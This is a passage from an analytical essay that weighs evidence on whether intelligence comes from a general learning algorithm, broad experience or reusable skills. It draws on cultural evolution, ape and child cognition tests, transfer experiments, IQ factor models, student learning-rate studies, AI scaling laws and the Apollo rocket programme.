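The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, instead attributes human success to reasoning about cause and effect. Plants and animals slowly evolve defences such as poisons, shells, speed and stealth, but people can devise a trap or an antidote within a lifetime. Pinker (2013), in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, treats language as a way of sharing what people work out. On this view, culture stores the know-how that people create by reasoning.

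This is a serious objection to Henrich's use of the lost explorers. Somebody had to be the first to wash nardoo, and the Yandruwandha may have reasoned their way to the method over a thousand years, even though three men failed to rediscover it in a few weeks.

Boyd and colleagues accept that people probably reason better than chimpanzees about causes, plans and other minds, but they think good designs can emerge with very little reasoning. An archer who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther might copy its thickness, its shape and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting matters. Another archer might then combine that plaiting with a good shape from the next village and make a better bow than any before it, without either man needing to know why it is better.

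They also argue that the ease of copying doesn't by itself explain why culture helps. Suppose a useful behaviour is worth 10, but the effort of working it out alone takes away 4, so an independent learner gains 6. A single imitator among such learners skips that effort and gains almost 10. Imitation therefore spreads, but then more imitators copy other imitators, and their information is more often out of date. Imitation stops spreading when imitators also gain 6 on average, which leaves the population no better off than if everyone had learned alone. Culture raises the average only if it improves the stock of knowledge, for example when people work things out in easy cases and copy in hard ones, or when each generation starts from a better design.

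This model weakens the simple claim that culture helps because copying saves effort. It weakens Pinker's claim about reasoning much less, since people who work things out in easy cases are reasoning. One of Boyd and colleagues' own examples also supports Pinker's claim. In 1824 the Greenlandic hunter Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he stopped paddling. He tried trailing a line, then attached a plate modelled on the rudders of European ships. Younger hunters copied him badly and, embarrassed by their crude rudders, hid them below the waterline, where they happened to work. Accident and imitation improved the device, but Reimer had identified a problem and borrowed a plausible solution from a different kind of boat.

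Reasoning seems to work best when mistakes show quickly. In the basket-making experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who started with no example to copy made baskets and improved them over repeated attempts. They could see at once if a basket leaked rice. The effects of eating badly prepared nardoo or manioc appear much more slowly and are more misleading, and inherited methods matter more for preparing these foods.

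### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If culture explains most human achievement, children who have not yet absorbed their culture should have little advantage over apes, except in learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

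| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding goals and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children have specialised social skills, not just more general intelligence than apes. The tie on space and quantities supports this conclusion, but the tie on causality is less convincing. Children did better than chimpanzees on all three tasks that required a judgement about cause and effect. Chimpanzees caught up only because of a single trial, pulling in a reward with a stick, in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded. Without that trial, the averages would be about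 80% for children and 63% for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to Pinker's view.

The overall social gap also depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which had three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, children would average about 69% and chimpanzees about 49%, which would roughly halve the gap but still leave a large one.

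The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) objects that the experimenters spoke to the children, who had been using language for about a year, and suspects that the children would have done much worse if the experimenters had stayed silent. All three species also had to respond to a human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant difference when apes did these tasks with their own species instead of a human, and that the children were actually shyer than the apes. This reply addresses the concern about unfamiliar people better than the concern about speech.

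The difference in age also weakens the tie as evidence against the general-algorithm view. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, and the children were two and a half. The tie could mean that the two species reason about objects equally well, or that children reach the same level faster, since a single test at one age can't measure a learning rate.

If broad human data were sufficient regardless of the learner, an ape raised among people should acquire human culture. The chimpanzees and orangutans in this study had grown up in close contact with human carers. Viki, a chimpanzee whom the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised in their home from the late 1940s, learned to say about four words. Speech is an unfair test because apes have poor control of their voices, but even without relying on speech, no ape has come near a human child's command of language, counting or tools.

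So human learners must differ from apes in some way, though not necessarily in general reasoning. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some useless extra steps, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. Boyd and colleagues think children are disposed to assume that a demonstrator's actions matter, which wastes effort on a puzzle box but is useful for learning to prepare manioc. A tendency to copy faithfully is part of a learning algorithm, because it affects how experience changes behaviour, and it could give learners access to an enormous amount of data without making them better at solving a problem from scratch. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that most of the relevant abilities exist to some degree in other species, and that reliance on culture probably selected for stronger versions in humans. If so, a modest initial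 difference could have grown over time.

### From human culture to AI

*Limits to Learning* takes this argument much further. It puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none" and credits the rest to imitation. It suggests that a cat could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set the connections in its brain directly. In the comments, the essay's author gives a rough count: ChatGPT has perhaps 100 billion to 1,000 billion adjustable weights, while a chimpanzee's brain has about 33,000 billion connections and so should have room for reading and writing, though someone would still need to devise a training method.

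That condition makes the example depend on the learning algorithm, because a method for setting connections from experience is a learning algorithm. The chimpanzee in this example has data and storage available but lacks the right algorithm. The count shows only that its brain may be large enough.

For the step to AI, the essay relies on scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and its training data. In a form that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the error is

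L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. If D stays fixed, making the model larger shrinks only the middle term. The essay is therefore right that size cannot fully make up for missing data. But the constants describe one family of models trained in one way, and a more sample-efficient algorithm could reduce the last term without any new text. The formula does not support the essay's claim that data limits intelligence to the same effect in any kind of system.

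The essay's better argument is that most new ideas fail, and a learner has to try them to find out which ones work. An AI system that had learned everything people know would still face this problem when it tried to go beyond that knowledge. The essay makes an exception for self-play in Go. That exception probably extends to any field in which a program can easily check answers, including much of mathematics and programming.

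Human culture also develops slowly, partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. Most of what people learn is lost when they die, and the next generation has to reconstruct it by watching and listening. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly and train one model on the attempts of thousands of copies. The essay partly accepts this, since it argues that a single AI could not get far beyond its training but warns that a large group of AI agents might build up their own culture. The limit it describes would then come mostly from learners being isolated and experiments being slow. Ten thousand copies of a model could share a finding about a new drug within minutes, but they would still have to wait months to see whether the patients got better.

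## How far a trained skill carries: digits, chess and borrowed solutions

A skill is most useful if it also works on problems the learner was never taught. Only the reusable-skill reading requires skills to transfer between unlike domains. Psychologists have tested for such transfer for more than a century and have found much less of it than we would expect if that reading were right.

### Eighty digits but only seven letters

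Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls him as about as typical an undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped to find.

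*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes Faloon's training more fully. An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake, so the length settled around the point where he succeeded half the time. He practiced for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years.

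On the fourth day, Faloon explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his span jumped, and he reported using a memory trick for the first time. He was a very good long-distance runner and had started treating groups of digits as running times. To him, 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, so he had one familiar thing to remember instead of four arbitrary digits. This doesn't work for a group like 896, because no running time includes 96 seconds. He later coded such groups as ages or dates. He remembered 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. After six months he could code 95% of the groups, 65% of them as running times and 25% as ages.

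Coding alone could not have taken him to 80 digits. In groups of three or four, 80 digits make at least twenty groups, still far too many to hold in mind as separate items. He also needed what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a way of organising the groups so that he could recall them in the right order. He stored these groups in long-term memory. In the early weeks he could recall almost nothing from a session afterwards, but after two years he could recall more than 90% of an hour's digits.

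Yet his span for random consonants was about seven, the same as other people's. The practice had apparently not improved his short-term memory in general. His code relied on what he knew about running, and he couldn't treat consonants as race times.

Faloon was only one student, but talent is unlikely to explain his success. Established experts chose their field, so nobody knows how gifted they were at the start, whereas Chase and Ericsson started with someone of average memory and watched the skill develop. Psychologists have treated digit span as a measure of a basic mental capacity and linked it to intelligence scores, but Faloon's span rose more than tenfold while that capacity seems to have stayed the same, so test scores may be misleading after training.

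The consonant test measured only what he could do with letters straight away, not how long he would have needed to invent a code for them, perhaps based on people's initials. Someone who has built one such system might well build the next faster.

### Chess masters and scrambled boards

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave three players, ranging from a novice to a master, five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. A related article by Simon and Chase (1973) compares more levels of skill. On positions from real games, masters did nearly as well as grandmasters. Players in the class just below master replaced about 72% of the pieces, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third, or eight pieces. When the same pieces stood on random squares, everyone from master to novice remembered only three or four.

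The usual explanation is that a master sees a real position as a few familiar clusters, such as a castled king behind its pawns, much as Faloon treated four digits as one running time. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 of these clusters. Players remember the mirror image of a real position less well than the original, which suggests that they have learned particular pieces on particular squares.

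The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the available experiments in 1996 and found that experts remember even random positions slightly better than novices do. A random board contains some familiar clusters by chance, and someone who knows tens of thousands of clusters will recognise more of them. People who had slightly better memories to begin with may also be more likely to become masters. Either effect could explain the result without chess improving memory in general.

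### A fortress and a tumour

Faloon's running times and a chess master's clusters are knowledge about one subject. A method, such as approaching a target from several sides, might be easier to use in other subjects. Gick and Holyoak tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

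Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines. The general splits up his army and sends each group down a different road, to arrive at the same time.

| What participants had | Found the solution |
|---|---:|
| No story | 8% |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, and no hint | 20% |
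| The same three stories, and a hint that one might help | 92% |
| Only the relevant story, before a hint | 43% |
| The same people, after a hint | 76% |

In the experiment with three stories, participants memorised them for what they thought was a test of recall, took a short break and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the twelve people given a hint solved it, as did three of the fifteen without one. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 parts, and all 27 people remembered that the roads spread out from the fortress like spokes. Most of those who failed therefore remembered the solution but did not see that it applied.

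Pedone (2001) gives similar overall figures for this experiment and a follow-up in 1983. About 10% of people solved the problem without help, and about 30% did so after a story from a remote subject. Roughly another 50% solved it once they had a hint.

Gick and Holyoak also had participants work on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorise the fortress story and then return to the problem. They were no more likely to notice the connection than people who had read the story first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) used other puzzles and found that participants did use relevant cues without being told to, when they came across them after leaving a problem unsolved. People can evidently notice such connections unprompted, but they often don't.

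The hint also made the task much easier than most real problems. As Gick and Holyoak point out, someone with three stories to choose from can try each one. A doctor with a real patient would have to find the right idea among everything she had learned.

Borrowing a solution can also narrow a person's thinking. Of the people who had read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those who had read the fortress story did. In another experiment, 45 students had to work out for themselves how to capture the fortress before they tried the tumour problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays out over time would not solve the problem, because they would still affect the tumour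 and the healthy tissue equally.

These results partly support the reusable-skill reading. People can apply a military idea to medicine if the two problems share enough structure, as this reading predicts. But broad experience also gives them more to search through, which could make the right idea harder to find. When two irrelevant stories were added, unprompted success fell from 43% to 20%, although with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. A student who has read widely may have the answer to a new problem in memory and still fail to solve it, and the same could be true of a language model.

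### Brain training, chess lessons and music lessons

The designers of brain-training programmes usually aim for a different kind of transfer. They hope that a demanding activity will strengthen a general faculty, such as working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds), and so improve everything that depends on it. Some people recommend chess and music lessons for children for the same reason.

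*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined ten meta-analyses of such programmes, each a statistical summary of many studies. It measured effects with *g*, the number of standard deviations by which the trained group improved more than the control group. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a *g* of 0.12 would be 1.8 points.

Sala and colleagues tried to remove two kinds of distortion. One is the placebo effect, in which people who know they are getting special training may expect to improve and try harder. To control for this, they looked separately at studies with active control groups, whose members did another engaging activity instead of nothing.

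The other distortion is publication bias. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, and small studies produce more striking results by chance. If there is bias, small published studies will tend to show larger effects than big ones. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results,

effect = *a* + *b* × (standard error)

where the standard error is larger for small, imprecise studies. The value of *a* is then an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find.

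The table shows the effects on abilities that the programmes did not train, such as reasoning, language and school performance.

| Training | No correction | Publication bias only | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
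| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All ten meta-analyses | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer was much better. Working-memory training improved scores on other memory tests by 0.30 before any correction and by 0.19 after both. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate analysis of 41 studies with 2,375 children, found that these gains were larger when the test more closely resembled the training.

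The final figure of 0.00 looks more exact than it is. When no correction produced evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. Only three chess studies had active control groups. Their average effect before the correction for publication bias was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit from chess is still possible. The placebo effect may not explain the drop in the active-controls column, because in studies with both active and passive control groups, the two groups tend to perform about equally.

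But these doubts affect only whether far transfer is absent or very small, since even the uncorrected average effect is 0.12. The typical study had about twenty people in each group, while Sala and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 would take about 175. Many of the exciting early results were therefore probably flukes.

Music remains the most disputed case. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* replies to a 2020 meta-analysis in which Sala and Gobet found no overall benefit from music training in the better-controlled studies. A reanalysis of the same data produced a significant effect. The reply objects that Sala and Gobet excluded near-transfer results for music training but not for the activities they compared it with. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as near transfer. Telling similar speech sounds apart is a language skill, but it also resembles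 telling notes apart. In a later review, *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala maintain that the overall far-transfer effect is zero and that the type of training makes little or no difference.

### Long and broad education

A defender of the reusable-skill reading can reply that most of these programmes train one narrow activity for weeks or months, while children study many subjects at school for years. Sala and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that a few weeks of training can hardly do more than years of schooling, which seem to have only a modest, though fairly consistent, effect on general ability. That is a good argument against brain training, but in making it they accept that long and varied learning has some general effect, which is the defender's point.

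Time alone does not seem to be enough for a skill to carry over to other tasks, since Faloon practised for two years. Many bilingual people have switched between languages since early childhood, but Paap, Majoubi and colleagues report that bilingualism has no detectable overall effect on executive function (control over attention and switching between tasks) after correction for publication bias. But both are cases of long practice at one kind of task, so neither tests the effect of a long and broad education. No experimenter could randomly assign children to ten years of narrow schooling to test this.

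The training studies also can't measure the value of skills that everyone in them already has. If the trained group and the control group can both read, count and follow instructions, any benefit from these abilities cancels out. Reading is probably the best example of a reusable skill, because someone who can read can learn chemistry from one book and tax law from another. It supports the general-data view in particular, since reading gives people access to what others know even if it doesn't improve their reasoning.

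Sala and colleagues conclude that schools should concentrate on field-specific knowledge instead of supposedly transferable skills. This seems right for chess lessons meant to improve mathematics, but it doesn't apply to reading or algebra, which are specific skills useful in many fields. Sala and colleagues give the similar example of analytic geometry, which helps students learn calculus because the two overlap, while there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should help.

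### A general ability to acquire narrow skills

Even if trained skills never transferred between unlike domains, people could still have a general ability to acquire them. Sala and colleagues accept that some people excel in several fields but attribute this to faster and better learning, not to transfer. A good general learning algorithm would also enable people to excel in several fields, so the lack of far transfer mainly counts against the reusable-skill reading.

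Some near-transfer results may favour the general-algorithm view. After both corrections, working-memory training improved scores on other memory tests by 0.49 in typical children but only 0.14 in adults. Sala and colleagues suggest that children learn new skills faster. If learning ability came mainly from earlier experience, adults should have gained more. But this comparison is weak, because the children and adults took part in different studies, and children may have had more room to improve.

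A more direct test would measure learning speed by teaching trained and untrained people something new to both groups and comparing how much practice each group needed. Sala and colleagues analysed scores from immediately after the training, because few studies had followed participants for longer. Training that raised no scores at that point but helped people learn their next subject in half the time would look like a failure.

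Faloon's skill with digits did not improve his memory for consonants, but he had built that skill from knowledge of running acquired for a different purpose. Unlike most people who read about the fortress, he made the connection without a hint, though he had already spent four days failing at the task.

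## Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

Practicing one task does little to improve performance on a very different one, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is probably also better than average at arithmetic, completing visual patterns and remembering a list of words. The correlations are often modest, but nearly all are positive. They are the main evidence from people for something general in the learner, because if people acquired each ability separately, strength in one would not predict strength in another.

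### How psychologists extract g

Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual patterns all correlate 0.5 with one another. If each is scored on an IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people who score 115 on one test average 107.5 on each of the others.

Psychologists summarise such a pattern with a general factor, called g. (It has nothing to do with the effect size *g* in the training studies.) In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

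score = λ × g + s

where all the quantities are measured from their averages, and scores and g are in standard deviations. The loading, λ, is how strongly the test reflects g, and s is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If the s terms are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. With three equal loadings, λ × λ = 0.5, so λ is about 0.71. The share of the variance in each test that g accounts for is λ², or 50%. In real sets of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test.

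Three tests aren't enough to check this model, because they give only three correlations and the model has three adjustable loadings, so it can fit almost any set of positive correlations. With four tests there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. Even a good fit doesn't show what g is, because the calculation uses only the correlations.

g also describes differences between people, not the mechanism they share. If every human brain had the same general learning algorithm, working equally well, that algorithm would contribute nothing to g, even though every score depended on it. On the other hand, a childhood illness that lowered all of a person's scores would contribute to g without being a way of learning anything.

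### A common cause, or abilities that help each other

The traditional explanation is that people differ in a single property of the brain that affects every test. Candidates include how fast the brain processes information and how much working memory can hold. A learning algorithm that works better in some people than in others would also qualify. But researchers haven't agreed on what the common cause is, and the correlations could arise without one.

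Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), showed this with a model they call mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. Reading teaches a child new words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Each ability grows according to the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of ability i, and the left side is how fast it is growing. The first term on the right describes growth without any help. It depends on a growth rate, aᵢ, and falls to zero as the ability reaches its own limit, Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

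xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

If three abilities each have a limit of 60 and every M is 0.2, all three settle at 100, because 60 + 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 100. If a child's limit for reading is 78 and her other limits are still 60, her reading settles at 120 and her other two abilities at 105. If the three limits vary independently and equally across many children, each pair of final abilities correlates at exactly 0.5, the same pattern as in the example with three tests. A psychologist would extract a g that accounts for half the variance, although no common cause produced it.

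Mutualism is compatible with the failures of far transfer if there are many abilities, because each one then needs to help the others only slightly. In the example above, whatever raises one ability by 20 raises the others by 5, and training studies have found nothing so large. But with ninety-nine abilities, an M of 1/109 is enough to produce correlations of 0.5, and a gain of 12 in one ability raises each of the others by only 1. A programme that improved working memory by 0.30 standard deviations would then improve reasoning by 0.025, which no ordinary training study could detect, so such studies can hardly test the model.

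### What a year of school adds

Test scores could also correlate because people learn the relevant skills in the same place. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of solving abstract problems on paper, so a child who is taught more of one is usually taught more of the others.

Schooling seems to raise test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 effect sizes from 42 datasets on more than 600,000 people. Students with higher scores tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, and the paper used only studies that tried to correct for this. Some adjusted for earlier test scores, some compared people before and after a change in compulsory schooling, and some compared children born just either side of the cut-off date for starting school. The estimates for each extra year of schooling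 ranged from about 1 IQ point in the studies that adjusted for earlier scores to about 5 in those that used birthdays.

The share of the variation in IQ that schooling could explain depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose years of schooling have a standard deviation of two. If each year adds 1 IQ point, schooling would account for under 2% of the variance in IQ, but if each year adds 5 points, it would account for 44%, though gains that large probably don't keep adding up year after year. Years of schooling also can't explain differences between children in the same class, who have had the same amount of schooling, although their teachers and homes may have differed.

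Researchers disagree about whether education raises g or only particular skills. An IQ score combines several tests, so it can rise either way. If education raises g, scores on every test should improve in proportion to how strongly the test is related to g. If it teaches particular skills, only scores on the tests that use those skills should improve. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in a group of Scots who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. A model in which education improved scores on particular tests fitted the results better than one in which it worked through g. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob later found gains in every broad category of ability, which seems more consistent with a rise in g, but a broad curriculum that taught many separate skills would have the same effect.

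### How fast students learn

An ordinary test score reflects both what someone already knows and how quickly they learned it. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They used 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners, in 27 datasets collected by tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The courses ranged from late elementary school to college and covered mathematics, science and languages.

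They divided each course into small skills called knowledge components. For example, a student can start on 2 × 8 − 30 by simply working from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first. These can therefore count as different components. For each student and component, the model is

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

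The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. They are useful here because going from 90% to 95% correct is harder than going from 50% to 55%, and log odds count it as a larger gain. The starting level and the learning rate are each an average plus one adjustment for the student and another for the component.

The typical student started at about 65% correct, even after lectures or readings, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The rows comparing starting levels use the average learning rate for everyone, and the rows comparing learning rates use the average starting level.

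| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting level: percentage correct | 55.2 | 75.2 |
| Starting level: attempts needed to reach 80% | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Learning rate: percentage points gained per attempt | 1.70 | 2.56 |
| Learning rate: attempts needed to reach 80% | 7.9 | 6.9 |

A student who starts low needs more than nine extra attempts, while one who learns slowly needs only one extra. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the researchers had hoped to find fast learners and study their methods.

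Koedinger and colleagues had expected students with better background knowledge to learn faster. They suggest that background knowledge mattered less than they expected because students can often learn the same skill in different ways. One student might follow an algebra example because she knows how to subtract negative numbers, while another who doesn't know how might picture a number line. Learning rates varied more in language courses, where students have to memorise arbitrary facts that they often can't work out another way, such as that English speakers put "the" before the names of oceans but not lakes.

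Two later studies found much the same. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to over 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles for learning rate ranged from under 4% of the average rate on one topic to about 26% on another, so students' rates were closer to "astonishingly similar" on some topics than on others. All three researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring program they studied, but they openly discuss problems with the model, such as its very uncertain estimates of the average student's starting level.

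*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* covers more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with better preparation in mathematics started higher on mathematical topics in chemistry, but they learned at almost the same rate as everyone else. The reusable-skill reading correctly predicts that mathematics helps with chemistry, but the similar learning rates count against it, since the help was apparently only a head start.

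### Are the rates really so similar?

The programs the students practised with corrected mistakes immediately, offered hints and showed worked answers. People who learn quickly on their own may do so because they notice their mistakes and find explanations themselves, and the software did much of this for everyone. The students may therefore have learned at similar rates because good teaching made up for differences in their learning ability. Koedinger and colleagues regard these favourable conditions as a way to compare students fairly, and limit most of their claims to such conditions. But they also conclude that, with these conditions and enough effort, anyone can learn anything they want.

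That conclusion goes well beyond the study's evidence, which covers small skills in courses the students were already taking. If a slower student needs eight attempts per component and a faster one needs seven, even a subject with a thousand components takes the slower student only about 14% more practice. But advanced mathematics also requires students to choose which components to use on an unfamiliar problem. The study did not measure how quickly people learn to do this, and they may differ much more in that ability.

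In the blog post *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the model leaves out what students learn before they start practising. Two students might hear the same lesson on a topic new to both. Afterwards, one can solve 75% of the problems and the other 55%, and both improve at the same rate from there. The model gives them equal learning rates and different starting levels, although one learned much more from the lesson. Koedinger and colleagues attribute different starting levels to earlier opportunities to learn, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. But they present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by counting those opportunities. Until someone does, an unknown part of the 20-point gap in starting levels could come from differences in learning speed.

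A companion post, *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, claims that the faster students learned twice as fast in log odds. This seems to be a mistake, because the gains in the table are 2.56 and 1.70, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio would be 2 if the slower learner started at 55% and the faster one at 75%, but both start at the same level in the model that produced those figures.

The most serious challenge concerns how the model estimates the rates. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original results. They then pointed out that some students had practised a skill a few times and others several hundred. In one online course, the 16% of practice sequences that were longer than ten attempts supplied 80% of the data.

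This matters because people usually improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to someone's first five attempts follows the steep part of the curve, while a line fitted to three hundred attempts mostly follows the flat part, where fast and slow learners look alike. The number of attempts also depends on how well a student does, since many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill.

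Lee and colleagues tried fitting their model to only the first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where they could make the comparison, the estimated spread of starting levels barely changed, but the spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The average learning rate also rose, so the relative difference between students grew by less than 118%. By a rough calculation from their medians, a student one standard deviation above average learns about 1.8 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below when the model uses all the data, and about 2.5 times as fast when it uses only the first ten attempts.

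Lee and colleagues don't claim that the larger figure is the true one. Shorter sequences contain less information, and a straight line still only approximates a curve. But their result means nobody can yet treat the small spread as a fact about learners. The replication by Simpson and colleagues doesn't resolve that question, because they used the same model on the same kind of data.

### What each view can claim

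People who hold the general-algorithm view can use g as evidence, but what it supports depends on whether g reflects how good a person's learning algorithm is. If it does, people with high g should gain more from each attempt, but the original results suggest that people differ little in how much they gain. If everyone's algorithm is about equally good, the similar rates make sense, but g must then come mostly from something else. Lee and colleagues found larger differences, which make it more plausible again that g reflects the quality of the algorithm but don't establish it.

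In the general-data view, unequal experience easily explains why students start at very different levels but learn at similar rates. The coverage interpretation of that view can also explain g, if people who get more experience in one domain usually get more in others. Mutualism fits the reusable-skill interpretation better, since it allows reading to help with everything else a child learns. But the limits in the mutualism model can be innate, so a supporter of either view could adopt it. The students in all 27 datasets had years of varied experience, so their similar learning rates can't show whether they needed that experience.

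The general-algorithm view predicts that people who learn chess quickly also learn chemistry quickly. Koedinger and colleagues did not test this, because they fitted their model to each dataset separately and did not compare the same person's learning rate in two unrelated subjects.

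## The Moon landing and the great discoveries

Supporters of both views also cite achievements much larger than anything in a classroom study, such as the Moon landing of July 1969. To judge whether the landing owed more to a general ability to learn or to experience with rockets, one can ask how far each new part of the Apollo programme was from what its makers already knew.

### From the V-2 to the Saturn V

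Wernher von Braun led the development of the V-2 missile. The German army first flew it successfully in 1942 and later forced concentration-camp prisoners to build it. Pumps drove alcohol and liquid oxygen into its engine, and gyroscopes kept it on course. After the war, the US Army brought von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to America. Their Redstone missile of 1953 was a larger descendant of the V-2, and a modified Redstone carried the first American into space in 1961. For the Saturn I, which flew later that year, the team clustered eight tanks of the Redstone's width around a wider tank from the Redstone's successor, the Jupiter. By the time the Saturn V flew in 1967, von Braun had worked on liquid-fuelled rockets for 35 years.

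Some of the steps were still large. The V-2's engine had a thrust of about 25 tonnes, while each of the five F-1 engines in the Saturn V's first stage had about 680, or 27 times as much. In early tests of the F-1, the burning gases sometimes began to oscillate and wrecked the engine within a fraction of a second. No theory could reliably predict this. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the oscillations, then changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the oscillations died out by themselves. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. Earlier engines had given them a good starting design, but they had to learn the rest by experiment.

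The route to the Moon came from outside von Braun's team. He at first wanted to assemble the ship in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer who had specialised in the vibrations of aircraft, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander goes down and comes back. The advantage follows from the rocket equation,

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv/vₑ)

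where Δv is the total change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Going down from lunar orbit and returning takes about 4 km/s, and the lander's exhaust moved at about 3 km/s, so the ratio is e^(4/3), or about 3.8. Every tonne that makes the round trip therefore needs 2.8 tonnes of fuel. Leaving the 5.5-tonne command module in orbit saved about 15 tonnes of fuel there, and much more at launch. Von Braun changed his mind in June 1962.

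Nobody had docked two spacecraft before 1966, but the idea behind this route to the Moon was older. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, and the self-taught engineer Yuri Kondratyuk had described the same route by about 1920.

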